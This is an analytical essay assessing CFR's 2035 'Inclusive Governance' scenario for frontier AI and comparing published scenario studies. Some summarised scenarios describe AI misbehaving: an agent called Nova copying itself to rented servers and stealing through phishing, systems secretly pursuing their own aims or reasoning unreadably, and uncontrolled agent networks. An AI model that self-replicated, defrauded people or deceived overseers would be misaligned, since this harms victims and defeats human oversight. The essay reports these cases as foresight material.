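# Widely distributed advanced AI under common enforceable rules: how plausible it is and whether it would be safe

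## What the scenario claims and the terms needed to judge it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Few organisations can make them today, because training one takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a small, very expensive workforce. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), 90 percent of the computing power for this work is in the United States and China, and companies in those two countries have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

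It is unclear whether that will last, or whether governments will ever agree on rules for the technology. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, based a study of the year 2035 on these two uncertainties. Between April and June 2026 it sent foreign policy specialists a questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, and 362 people responded. Inclusive Governance is CFR's name for the future in which the ability to build frontier AI spreads widely and the major countries hold to common rules.

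### Two dimensions and four worlds

Respondents placed the world of 2035 on two sliders. The capability slider runs from "two to three actors" able to build frontier systems to dozens of actors with "independent frontier development capacity". The governance slider runs from a world where all major countries "adhere to common rules with enforcement mechanisms" to one where each major country "operates its own competing framework". Combining the ends of the two sliders gives four possible worlds.

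| | Common rules with enforcement | Competing national frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three actors can build frontier AI | Regulated Bipolarity: a couple of builders work under rules that every major country shares | Contested Hegemony: a couple of builders dominate, and no common rules bind them |
| Dozens of actors can build frontier AI | Inclusive Governance: many independent builders work under one enforced set of rules | Fragmented Multipolarity: many independent builders work under whatever rules their own governments choose |

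In its questionnaire, CFR defines each world only by its pair of labels. Neither slider measures who wrote the rules, so "Inclusive" does not imply that everybody helped write them. A world would still qualify if the United States and China drafted the rules between them and every other major country signed under pressure.

Several words in the definitions need precise meanings before anyone can judge whether the scenario has come true. "Frontier" is the easiest, because CFR told respondents to treat it as a moving target, which makes the condition much harder to meet than it first looks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, and they conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. By 2035, then, dozens of countries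 may be able to train systems far better than any that existed in 2026 and still not be at the frontier, because the leaders will have advanced further.

"Actor" could mean a firm or a country, and the choice changes the starting point. Brandt and Segal's report on the results, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), refers to "states and nonstate actors", so firms count as well as governments. Woodward and Rogoyski name systems from four American firms (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google) as examples of the frontier. Counting firms therefore already gives more actors than the "two to three" at one end of the slider, while counting countries gives two. Thirty laboratories in California and eastern China would satisfy the wording of "widely distributed" but change very little for governments other than those of the United States and China.

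No actor would count as independent if the word were taken literally. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even the two leading countries rely on foreign suppliers for the lithography machines that print advanced chips and on Taiwanese factories to make the chips. Under a weaker, more useful definition, an actor is independent if no one else can stop its next training run at short notice by withdrawing chips, cloud access or permission.

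Answers in the middle of the scale are hard to classify. Eight builders would be more than two or three but well short of dozens. Elsewhere in the same questionnaire, CFR sets a far lower bar, describing five or more actors at or near the frontier as "genuine multipolarity". Brandt and Segal divide answers at the midpoint of the slider, so a respondent who moved it just past halfway counts as expecting diffusion to dozens. Their article also reports scores in the opposite direction to its own coding note, so a low governance score means little coherence. It helps to separate a strict and a loose version of the scenario, because evidence for the loose version is not evidence for the strict one. The strict version is the corner of the grid, where both end points hold in full. The loose version is the whole quarter of the grid around that corner, which could include a world with fifteen builders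 and rules that most big countries mostly obey.

### What "widely available" can mean

CFR's capability slider covers only the ability to build, but everyday talk about AI becoming widely available combines several things. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that AI companies were similarly unclear when they spoke of "democratising" their products, and distinguished four meanings: wider use, wider development, wider sharing of profits, and wider say in governance. They stress that these can conflict and that spreading use, development or profits is not good in itself.

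Their scheme needs two changes to fit CFR's scenario. Governance has to be removed, because it has its own slider. Use has to be split in two, because running a model on one's own machines differs from using a model that runs on someone else's. Woodward and Rogoyski emphasize this difference, which they describe as one between training a model and inference, meaning running a trained model. That leaves four meanings: being able to build frontier AI, to run it, to use it through a service, and to share in its gains.

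A country can be able to build frontier AI without anyone there running or using it, and without earning any money from it. Suppose an invented country, Belmark, has twelve million people, cheap hydropower and a rich state fund. The fund pays a local laboratory to train a frontier model on machines leased abroad. The lease ends when the training does, the defence ministry locks the finished model in a vault, and the government bans foreign chatbots as a security risk.

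In another version of the example, Belmark has a state data centre but no laboratory. Its engineers download a frontier open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and keep it ready for a national emergency. Belmark can run frontier AI, and no foreign government can switch it off. But Belmark could not have made the model, offers the public no service, and earns nothing from keeping the system in reserve.

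If Belmark had no data centre either, and nine in ten adults subscribed to an American assistant, use would be close to universal. But the fees would go abroad, as would the work that Belmark's translators and call centres used to do, so the country might well end up poorer on balance. Its access would also last only as long as the supplier's government permitted. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a real case. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July.

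Finally, suppose Belmark has no laboratory, data centre or subscriptions, but receives a cheque once a year. Seger and colleagues describe the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI firms to bind themselves to give away part of their profits once these exceed a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, such as one percent. Belmark would then share in the gains from AI without developing or using it.

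The same gaps appear in real countries, though less neatly. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 70.1 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the first quarter of 2026, the highest share of any country. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked 21st with 31.3 percent. The Emirates also trains its own models, but Woodward and Rogoyski list American chips and export conditions among the country's remaining dependencies.

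Many countries cannot run advanced models either. In most of them, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), data centres lack the processors for advanced work, so the practical choice is between running limited models on ordinary servers and sending data to a foreign provider. This gap is much cheaper to close than the gap in training. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic capacity to run capable models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for a frontier training programme in 2026. They also cite projections that training will cost one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027.

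Many of the figures people quote in support of the scenario measure something else. CNAS (2026) counted 67 countries and the European Union backing "sovereign AI" projects by mid-2026, up from 16 governments in 2023. But the index includes any government-backed project tied to national strategic interests with material public investment in domestic computing, models or data, so a data centre that runs other people's models can qualify. It is also not obvious that most governments should want to build their own AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier.

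Having many builders would not guarantee wide access or benefit either. If Inclusive Governance came about with three dozen builders, each a different state, more than 150 of the United Nations' 193 members would still build no models. Whether they could run the models, use them or profit from them would depend on facts that CFR's two sliders leave out, though CFR asks separately who will capture the productivity growth. Brandt and Segal also suspect that respondents understood diffusion differently when answering the capability question, and that this may partly explain why their answers split into two camps.

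### How strong a rule has to be

"Common rules" can mean an equally wide range of things. In the weakest form, governments only declare shared principles, such as that frontier AI ought to be safe. Binding duties are stronger, because a state that ignores them breaks the law. The rules can also include verification, which lets others check whether a state complies, and penalties for states that do not.

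Belmark can have any of these without the others. Its president might sign a declaration on safe AI, with nothing else changing. Its parliament might ratify a treaty that obliges the country to test every frontier model before release, but nobody outside the laboratory can tell whether the tests took place. Belmark might let foreign inspectors count its chips and read its training records to calm its neighbours, although no treaty limits what it may train. Or a chip-exporting power might cut off supplies because it dislikes what Belmark's laboratory is doing. That last case is punishment without a common rule, and the American directive of June 2026 came close to it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Washington acted without published criteria and, at first, without exceptions for allies.

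CFR's end point requires the upper levels, so neither a declaration nor a treaty that relies on each party to report on itself is enough. The questionnaire makes this explicit in another item, on whether a treaty will be in force by 2035 with legally binding obligations on frontier AI and "a verification or enforcement mechanism beyond voluntary reporting". CFR's comparison is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Because of the "or", inspections without penalties would satisfy the treaty item, whereas the slider refers to enforcement. The atomic agency mostly inspects and reports, and leaves serious punishment to governments and the UN Security Council.

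The treaty and the slider may not match in other ways. A treaty can be in force without China or the United States, in which case the major countries do not share common rules. Governments could also reach common rules without a treaty, by passing matching laws or adopting standards that the leading firms wrote.

A larger gap is that the slider doesn't specify what the rules require. If every major country enforced the same duty to label AI-generated pictures, and had no other AI rules to disagree about, the definition would arguably be met, but dangerous systems would be no less dangerous. Anyone who claims that Inclusive Governance would be safe therefore has to say which duties the rules impose and at what stage they apply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines a middle power in AI as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer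 and so cannot regulate a model at the point of its creation, though it can influence how companies deploy the model on its territory. Today, frontier models are created in two countries. If frontier laboratories spread across thirty, each of the thirty governments would have to apply a common rule on training at home.

### Plausible, probable, desirable

CFR presents its four worlds as "plausible alternative futures", which is a modest claim. A future is plausible if it does not contradict itself or anything well established, and if there is a believable path to it from the present. Two futures can both be plausible even if they cannot both happen.

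Probability is a matter of degree. If the four worlds are the four quarters of the grid, their probabilities sum to 1, so raising one means lowering another. The sum is less than 1, perhaps much less, if the worlds are only the four corners, because much of the likely future lies nearer the middle of the grid. Most of CFR's respondents expected little coherence in governance, which affects how probable Inclusive Governance is but not how plausible it is.

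Calling a scenario desirable is a value judgement, independent of both. CFR partly separates this judgement from prediction. Besides asking people what they expected, it had them rank the four worlds from most to least stabilising, defining stability by the likelihood of great power conflict, crisis and systemic disruption. But a stable world can still be bad to live in, so even a clear ranking would not settle which is most desirable. Readers can easily slip from "this would be good" to "this could happen" to "this is where things are heading", because each step seems small.

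Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, describes scenario planning as a family of methods for testing strategies against several plausible futures instead of betting on one. It argues for this approach because both AI experts and trained forecasters have predicted the field poorly. Suppose Belmark's finance minister must choose between a frontier laboratory and a data centre for open-weight models. The data centre is a hedge against a foreign cut-off in Contested Hegemony and is still useful in the other three worlds, if the supply of good open models holds up. The laboratory makes sense mainly where a country of Belmark's size can keep pace with the leaders. The minister can work this out without knowing which world will come, and also learns that the next thing to forecast is whether the cost of keeping pace will fall. The Atlantic Council's *Three worlds in 2035*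 says its scenarios have a similar purpose, which is to show how present choices might lead to better or worse outcomes.

An assessment of Inclusive Governance should first define the scenario precisely. The definition should say whether the scenario covers a whole quarter of the grid or only its extreme corner, whether capability is spread among firms or countries, what duties the rules impose, and how compliance is checked and violations are penalized. The assessment should then estimate separately how likely capability is to spread and how likely governments are to bind themselves, because the evidence on spread (costs, chips, published models) is mostly different from the evidence on what governments will accept.

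The chance of Inclusive Governance is the chance that capability spreads, multiplied by the chance of coherent common rules *given that it has spread*. Suppose, for illustration, that capability has a 50 percent chance of spreading, and that common rules have a 20 percent chance if it does and a 40 percent chance if it stays with a few. Inclusive Governance then has a 10 percent chance, which is 50 percent times 20 percent. Using the overall chance of common rules, 30 percent, would wrongly give 15 percent. Spread could instead make common rules more likely, if many capable states press for a common framework. Rules may also affect how far capability spreads. Seger and colleagues explain that if the public, given a say, prefers to restrict access to certain systems, then more democratic governance means less open development.

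It makes sense to ask whether such a world would be safe only after that. Convergence Analysis warns that preferences about single factors do not carry over to combinations, and someone might welcome dozens of frontier laboratories if inspections work but dread them otherwise. Control must be tested separately, because the number of builders does not determine who can decide outcomes for everyone else. For example, thirty laboratories could all obey the same rules and still depend on one company for their chips.

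## Building the scenario: how published studies have done it

Researchers have built these scenarios in different ways. Some list many uncertain factors and search through the combinations. Others cross two factors and write a story for each cell of the grid, or start from a world they would like and work back to the present. The choice of method can exclude a world like Inclusive Governance before anyone has considered how likely it is. Most published scenarios close to it have either many builders of advanced AI or rules shared by the major powers, but not both.

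### Searching through combinations

CFR's two sliders give four corners, but morphological analysis can handle many more factors. An analyst first lists the factors that could shape the future, called dimensions, and the possible states of each, called conditions. Picking one condition from every dimension gives one possible world. In the last step, called cross-consistency assessment, the analyst compares the conditions two at a time and discards every world containing a pair that could not both hold.

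A small invented example has three dimensions. Training a frontier model either takes so many specialised chips that only two or three actors can afford it, or has become cheap enough to do on ordinary computers. The number of builders is either two or three, or dozens. Governments check compliance by counting specialised chips, by inspecting laboratories, or not at all. That makes twelve possible worlds (two times two times three). Dozens of builders cannot exist where only two or three can afford to train, which rules out three worlds. Counting specialised chips achieves nothing where nobody needs them, which rules out another two. Of the remaining seven, only one has both dozens of builders and any checking. In that world, training is cheap and inspectors visit laboratories. The exercise does not show whether this world is likely, but it does show that its inspectors would have to find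 laboratories that need no special equipment.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), of the US National Intelligence University, applied the method on a far larger scale in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They used 14 dimensions. Six describe the technology, including how capable it becomes, how fast it changes and how widely it spreads. Three cover competition and risk, and five cover control, such as who develops advanced AI first and how strong international governance is. They report 47 conditions, but their table lists 46, and their total of 15,116,544 possible worlds is based on 46. That is too many scenarios to read, but a patient team could work through the 981 pairs of conditions from different dimensions.

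Two of the dimensions, diffusion and international governance, are similar to CFR's sliders. Respondents rated how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security. The table shows the average ratings out of 100. A higher impact rating means a more disruptive condition.

| Condition | Meaning | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised diffusion | Advanced AI is widely available through open-source networks and takes few resources | 49 | 40 |
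| Multipolar diffusion | Leading companies in several countries make the discoveries and are technologically level | 66 | 56 |
| Centralised diffusion | One laboratory or government programme has the system | 38 | 75 |
| Strong international governance | Safety regimes and multilateral agreements, with verification like nuclear inspections | 43 | 15 |
| Moderate international governance | Well-established norms and an agreed framework of safety standards | 49 | 34 |
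| Weak international governance | Governments only react to events, or cooperate less than before | 44 | 73 |

CFR's dozens of independent builders would fall between the decentralised and multipolar conditions. Strong governance is close to the upper end of CFR's other slider because it includes verification.

The researchers approached university programmes on AI risk, safety teams at companies including DeepMind and OpenAI, organisations that study existential risk, machine learning researchers, and analysts in defence and intelligence. They also recruited through online forums and conferences on AI safety, so the sample probably leaned towards people who already worried about the technology. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found too speculative. Respondents reported their own expertise, and those with only basic knowledge gave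 ratings that varied widely.

Respondents had almost no collective view on how likely weak, moderate and strong governance were. They had a much clearer view of impact, and rated the world as less disrupted both when governance was stronger and when AI was more widely spread. Their likelihood ratings are not probabilities of rival outcomes, since the three diffusion ratings add up to 153 and the three governance ratings to 136, and the researchers had told people to judge each condition on its own. So nobody estimated how likely strong governance would be *if* advanced AI were widely available, the number that Inclusive Governance depends on.

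Kilian and colleagues then averaged the two ratings for each pair of conditions, which gives decentralised diffusion with strong governance a likelihood score of 46. But two conditions cannot be more likely to occur together than the less likely one is to occur. If the ratings were probabilities, the chance of this pair would be at most 43 percent, and about 21 percent if the two conditions were independent. The averages can sort pairs roughly into high and low, but they don't measure the probability that both conditions will hold.

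The team also found two groups of conditions whose ratings rose and fell together. One contained centralised diffusion, weak governance, an arms race, a sudden leap in capability and the arrival of advanced AI within 20 years. The other contained decentralised and multipolar diffusion, strong governance, international cooperation and a wait of more than 40 years. The second group is the study's closest match to Inclusive Governance, which it links to the late arrival of advanced AI. However, the ratings for wide distribution and strong governance may have moved together simply because respondents found both reassuring, so the pattern is weak evidence that either helps to bring about the other.

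Finally, an algorithm sorted the scored pairs into four clusters, from which the authors wrote four scenarios. Clustering groups pairs with similar scores, whether or not they would fit in the same world, so the scenarios' coherence depends heavily on the consistency check. The authors' example of an inconsistent pair is one in which a condition refers to itself, which is more a duplicate than a contradiction. They also report 1,120 pairs in the final model, more than the 981 available, so some pairs must be in it twice.

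None of the four stories combines wide distribution with strong international governance. In Balancing Act, capability is decentralised but cooperation has collapsed. Countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic, the big technology companies lose their lead, and scattered networks of scientists work towards advanced AI, which arrives after about 2062. Accelerating Change comes closer, because leading companies in several countries have powerful systems and governance is moderately good, although blocs of nations compete and corporations are taking over power from states. Shadow Intelligent Networks is about a widespread web of interacting AI agents that could run out of control, and Emergence is about a secret programme that makes a sudden leap during an arms race.

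The study is now mainly of historical interest. The newest systems it covers are from 2022, such as the image generator DALL-E 2, and respondents thought AI able to do most human cognitive tasks was more likely to take 20 to 40 years than to arrive sooner. Its ratings record what one group of people believed then, but the method of breaking a future into conditions and testing them in pairs does not depend on those beliefs. Researchers could repeat it today with better questions.

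### Many builders without common rules

RAND, an American research organisation, used a smaller grid and longer stories. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) described eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They reviewed existing writing on AI and geopolitics, drafted scenarios, and then tested and revised the drafts through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. They chose futures for the size of their consequences and deliberately included unlikely ones, so a future's inclusion is not evidence that it is probable.

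RAND's grid sorts futures by whether a single actor leads or several race closely, and by four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, it strengthens America's adversaries, it weakens both, or development stops.

The future most similar to "Inclusive Governance" is "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads". Companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. Observers worry at first, but the balance of power holds because military defences improve as fast as the means of attack. Widespread AI tools also make it cheaper for ordinary organisations to fend off cyberattacks. American firms, universities and defence organisations put AGI to work quickly. The United States and its allies restrict access to the chips, data and other inputs needed to train the most advanced systems. American and European regulators agree on a single approach, which lets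 companies deploy AGI rapidly in both markets and keeps it away from geopolitical adversaries. China and Russia cannot make full use of their own breakthroughs and fall further behind.

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario depends on several conditions. The United States must keep its lead in research and talent, which takes steady investment, and private investors will keep investing only if AGI earns them money. The allies must keep cooperating on export controls, because the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone. Developers must be able to make AGI reliable, which Pavel and colleagues call a significant assumption. Being ahead must also bring an advantage, which they concede is unclear, since a country following close behind might get most of the benefits anyway.

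This world has several builders in several countries, perhaps enough for the loose version of Inclusive Governance. But its rules fall well short of that scenario, because they are transatlantic and partly meant to hold back a major country that builds AGI itself. It would sit closer to competing national frameworks than to common rules on CFR's governance slider, even if the EU and the US cooperated well.

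RAND's The Wild Frontier has far more builders and hardly any rules. Export controls fail and new manufacturers catch up, so advanced chips are everywhere. The models spread too, because developers publish them, thieves steal them, or AGI turns out to be cheaper to make than anyone expected. Governments, companies and political radicals all have their own AGI. Leading developers try to keep the most powerful systems under control, but others who accept more risk train similar systems anyway. People give AGI tasks too complicated for a human to check, and some systems malfunction and damage critical infrastructure. Governments have to deal with all this at once and lose power to everybody else.

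In this scenario, the rules fail because AGI spreads so widely. Each new developer may have different aims and safety standards, and competition rewards those who move fastest. The argument is reasonable, but the RAND grid has no cell in which AGI is this cheap and governments still agree to inspect one another's laboratories. The RAND study compares The Wild Frontier to American fears in the 1960s, when China's first nuclear test made it seem that many more states would soon build the bomb. Most of those states never did, so the comparison is as much a reason to be cautious about the prediction as to accept it.

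The grid's design also makes Inclusive Governance hard to find. RAND's "decentralised" futures include Cold War 2, in which the United States and China crowd out all other competitors, a world CFR would place at the concentrated end of its slider. None of the four outcomes is specifically for rivals who prosper together. Pavel and colleagues mention a future in which the United States and its adversaries both gain relative to the rest of the world, but they include it in the columns for American and adversary advantage. They also showed interviewees a New Renaissance scenario, in which AGI development continues under strict controls and science flourishes, but it is not among the final eight.

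In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five scenarios and arranged them by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. They describe the placements as approximate. According to *The future of AI*, the Centre's summary of the project, the team chose the scenarios to provoke thought as well as for plausibility.

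In an ending called Decentralised Mayhem, a fictional American company publishes a powerful open-weight model late in 2027, with built-in protections against harmful modification. A group of researchers breaks the protections by December. Criminals use the unprotected versions to automate hacking, and ransomware cripples shops, logistics networks and town governments. The United States, the European Union and China then hurriedly pass matching laws against publishing any model trained with more than 10^26 floating point operations of computation.

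In this scenario, AI spreads first and common rules follow, which is one conceivable route to Inclusive Governance. But the rule is meant to end the spread, and nobody can recall the models already out. A summit meant to extend cooperation draws mostly Western countries. The spread is also limited to the ability to run and alter a model, and doesn't include the ability to build one.

### Common rules with few builders

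Özcan and colleagues come much closer to CFR's idea of enforced common rules in another scenario, Diplomacy. It opens in late 2027, when an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly through phishing and draining cryptocurrency wallets. The sum is small, but the public is alarmed and governments start to take warnings about AI seriously. They hold a summit, pool money for safety research and draw up vague plans for a monitoring agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

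In February 2029 a leading developer announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release. It asks the US and Chinese governments to ban all models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally. Neither government will stop development at home, because each fears that the other would carry on in secret. Instead, both forbid their companies to release more capable models and ban open-source models trained with more than 10^27 floating point operations.

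The story then has two endings. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn in October 2029 how to detect whether an AI system is being deceptive. Six months later they have a general solution to the problem of AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims, and governments can require companies to use it. After a year of debate, the United States, the European Union, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that sets up a licensing system for advanced AI.

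The terms are unusually specific for a scenario. Signatories agree on a capability threshold for private development, review it every year and can raise it by a supermajority vote. A company that wants a licence must apply standard safety techniques and accept audits and on-site inspections. It pays a lump-sum fee and a 25 percent tax on AI, and the signatories divide the proceeds by a formula based on population and development needs. The atomic agency expands to enforce the rules because there is little time to set up a new institution.

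This is very near the top of CFR's governance slider. The treaty also spreads some of the gains from AI to countries that build none. But the licensing process is so bureaucratic that only a few companies get through it, and people begin to worry about the power of those that do. Licensed Utopia therefore resembles Regulated Bipolarity more than Inclusive Governance, partly because of its own rules. A country outside the treaty soon tries to steal a licensed model. The attempt fails, but investigators discover that someone has blackmailed two researchers into handing over important technical secrets.

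The other ending, Unstable Pause, has the same history up to 2029, but in this one safety research stalls. New systems no longer reason in text that people can read, which makes them much harder to inspect. The ban on releasing advanced models makes this worse, because safety institutes and universities outside the United States cannot get access to the systems they are trying to make safe. The great powers gradually lose trust in each other. Which ending occurs depends mostly on whether a scientific discovery comes in time, and diplomats have little influence over that.

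RAND's treaty scenario, The Corked Bottle, is more pessimistic about whether signatories would comply. After a serious AI accident, the United States, China and other countries agree to restrict AGI development and admit international monitors to their data centres. The United States and China then secretly break the treaty. Because the monitoring is patchy, each watches the other for indirect signs of cheating, such as a sudden run of scientific breakthroughs. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI remains hard and expensive to develop, and that only a few actors could build it in any case.

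In one team's scenario, a treaty leaves few builders, while in the other's, a treaty is possible partly because there are few. That both scenarios combine a treaty with few builders is a sign of what people find easy to imagine. It is not evidence that a treaty among many builders would fail, because neither team set out to construct a scenario with one.

### Starting from a goal or from an assumption

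Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* takes the opposite approach to RAND's catalogue of extreme outcomes, presenting two futures that its authors think are both desirable and realistic. In one, people rely on controllable and often narrow AI tools that speed up progress without replacing human judgement. The other is called d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration. In it, progress in science, government and infrastructure comes from the bottom up, driven by technologies that help people coordinate. This future owes much to the programmer Vitalik Buterin, one of the project's advisers, who argues for speeding up defensive technologies.

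The d/acc pathway runs to 2035, the same year as CFR's survey, and treats wide distribution as a goal. But decentralisation and democracy do not by themselves require major countries to enforce one set of rules. A bottom-up world might have hundreds of overlapping arrangements that people follow because they are useful.

*Two new AI futures mapped out*, an announcement of the project, presents the pathways as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. Foresight also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, on questions about key milestones, with a $5,000 prize pool for comments. This is a sensible addition to a hopeful scenario, because forecasters can disagree more usefully about a dated event than about a whole vision. But forecasts for single milestones do not give the chance of the whole path, which also depends on how the milestones are related. Suppose a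 path needs five milestones, each with a 70 percent chance. The chance of all five is about 17 percent if they are independent, and 70 percent if they always happen together or not at all.

Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman start from the assumptions behind existing policies. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, they set out eight possible AI worlds and look for a strategy that would serve the United States across them. One question is whether frontier AI is easy to copy. People who want Washington to put frontier innovation first assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to replicate. Those who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. If either group is wrong, its strategy wastes resources, and the United States could lose its lead.

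The ease of copying matters just as much to Inclusive Governance, and it affects both halves of the scenario. If copying is easy, a discovery made in one laboratory soon reaches the others, and dozens of builders might stay close to the frontier. Copying would leave them slightly behind, but a lag of a few weeks would make little practical difference. But a laboratory that ignores the rules could catch up just as quickly. If copying is hard, governments have fewer laboratories to watch, but the world probably has fewer builders than the scenario needs.

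Sullivan and Feldman want to secure the American advantage whatever happens. By that standard, a world where thirty countries are level with the United States might be a failure even if all of them obeyed the same rules. Their eight worlds can help in thinking about how AI spreads, but CFR's scenario needs a different test of success.

### Where construction goes wrong

One cause can move both axes of a scenario grid, which is easy to overlook. Pavel and colleagues warn that their axes are not fully independent. Cheaper training, for example, would bring in more developers and make it harder for the United States to dominate AI or to protect its position with export controls. The cost of training could also move both of CFR's sliders.

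Suppose frontier training is equally likely to become cheap or stay expensive. If it becomes cheap, capability has an 80 percent chance of spreading to dozens of builders, but common rules have only a 10 percent chance, because governments cannot keep track of so many laboratories. If it stays expensive, spread has a 20 percent chance and common rules have a 50 percent chance. Suppose also that spread and common rules are otherwise independent. Overall, capability has a 50 percent chance of spreading and common rules have a 30 percent chance. The chance of both is 9 percent, lower than the 15 percent that multiplying those two figures would give. Cheap training contributes 4 points (half of 80 percent times 10 percent) and expensive training contributes 5 (half of 20 percent times 50 percent).

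These numbers are invented, but more than half of the 9 percent comes from the case where training is expensive, although most people who imagine dozens of builders probably imagine cheap training. Dozens of expensive laboratories could exist if governments paid for them, as they do for space programmes. They would be large, dependent on public money and hard to hide, and therefore easier to regulate. This scenario differs from The Wild Frontier with a treaty added at the end. Anyone building Inclusive Governance should write out both, because they would need different kinds of rules.

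The order of events also matters, because rules can change how many actors have access to frontier AI. In Decentralised Mayhem governments ban the publication of powerful models, and in Licensed Utopia they license a handful of companies. A writer has to explain why a treaty's signatories would allow dozens of new developers if the treaty comes first, or why all those developers would agree to be bound by it if advanced AI spreads first.

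A scenario can also include "strong governance" without explaining how anyone would enforce it. In the survey by Kilian and colleagues, it was one condition among dozens, so a respondent could rate it without considering how it would be enforced. Licensed Utopia is much more detailed. Officials in the story fear that either power might run a secret AI project, and the technology for checking is not ready. Two years later the atomic agency is enforcing the treaty, but the story does not explain how its inspectors would find a hidden data centre or what would happen to a government that cheated.

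A good way to find such gaps is to follow one violation from beginning to end. If Belmark, the invented country of twelve million people, has signed a treaty with thirty other builders and its laboratory secretly trains a model above the permitted threshold, somebody outside Belmark has to notice. The scenario should include what alerts them, such as a surge in electricity use, an unexplained order of chips, or a worried employee. They also need the right to inspect the laboratory. If they find the model, some government or institution must be willing to penalize Belmark, and must still be willing when the offender is the United States or China. The Corked Bottle is more convincing here than Licensed Utopia, because the great powers cheat in it and the other parties have trouble proving anything.

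In RAND's scenario of a coalition of democracies, the rules cover only one bloc. China also has AGI but is not a party to them, so recruiting more democracies would not make the rules common while China stayed outside. People inside the bloc could still mistake its rules for common ones, because its regulators work closely together and a company that sells only in America and Europe might notice no gap.

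Scenario writers can guard against this by giving each major country a reason to stay in. China has no such reason in the RAND story, where the rules exist partly to keep it from getting advanced chips. In Licensed Utopia, the signatories share the revenue from licence fees and the AI tax, and any country that left would presumably lose its share. A scenario with dozens of builders would need a stronger incentive, since a country that can train its own frontier models has less need for shared revenue.

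## Judging whether the ability to build advanced AI will spread

Inclusive Governance needs dozens of laboratories that can each train frontier models, and most of those laboratories do not exist yet. Whether they will exist by 2035 depends largely on two opposing trends. Training a model of any given quality gets cheaper every year, but the standard for frontier AI also rises. Laboratories that are behind can take shortcuts, such as building on a published model or hiring a leader's staff, but the leaders can block some of these.

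### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how rising compute efficiency can both spread AI and keep the biggest spenders ahead. Compute efficiency is the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training. Performance is p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where fₕ converts an investment of i dollars into operations and fₐ converts those operations into performance. Over time, fₕ improves as chips deliver more operations per dollar, and fₐ improves as algorithms get more performance out of each operation.

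As chips and training algorithms improve, reaching a given level of performance takes less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The access effect might allow the invented country of Belmark to train a model in 2030 as good as the best of 2026. But because of the performance effect, a leading firm that spent no more in 2030 than in 2026 would by then have a much better model.

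New abilities therefore tend to appear first in the models of whoever spends most. Mid-sized companies can reproduce them later, and eventually individuals can too, but by then the biggest spenders usually have models with newer abilities.

This lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so being ahead no longer matters. School competition mathematics may have reached the same point. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 98.6 percent on one set of these problems, against 99.5 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language,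 GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

A small lead can also matter a great deal where people compete directly, as in financial trading and in court. A leader that loses its technical advantage may still keep customers who have built their work around its products.

### A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute

Suppose Belmark's laboratory has 1/100 of the leading firm's compute, and that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, with every laboratory learning the improvements at once. If Belmark's compute stays the same, it reaches the leader's *present* level after t years, where 3^t = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. If Belmark also multiplies its compute by five every year, the combined improvement is fifteenfold a year, and it reaches that level in ln 100 / ln 15, or about 1.7 years.

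The leader will keep advancing while Belmark develops the ability to build advanced AI. The table shows how much more compute the leader would have by the time Belmark succeeds, depending on what each does in the meantime.

| Belmark's compute | Leader's compute | Years for Belmark to reach the leader's present level | Leader's compute at that point, as a multiple of Belmark's |
|---|---|---|---|
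| Stays the same | Stays the same | 4.2 | 100 |
| Stays the same | Grows 5x a year | 4.2 | About 85,000 |
| Grows 5x a year | Grows 5x a year | 1.7 | 100 |
| Grows 5x a year | Grows 2x a year | 1.7 | About 21 |
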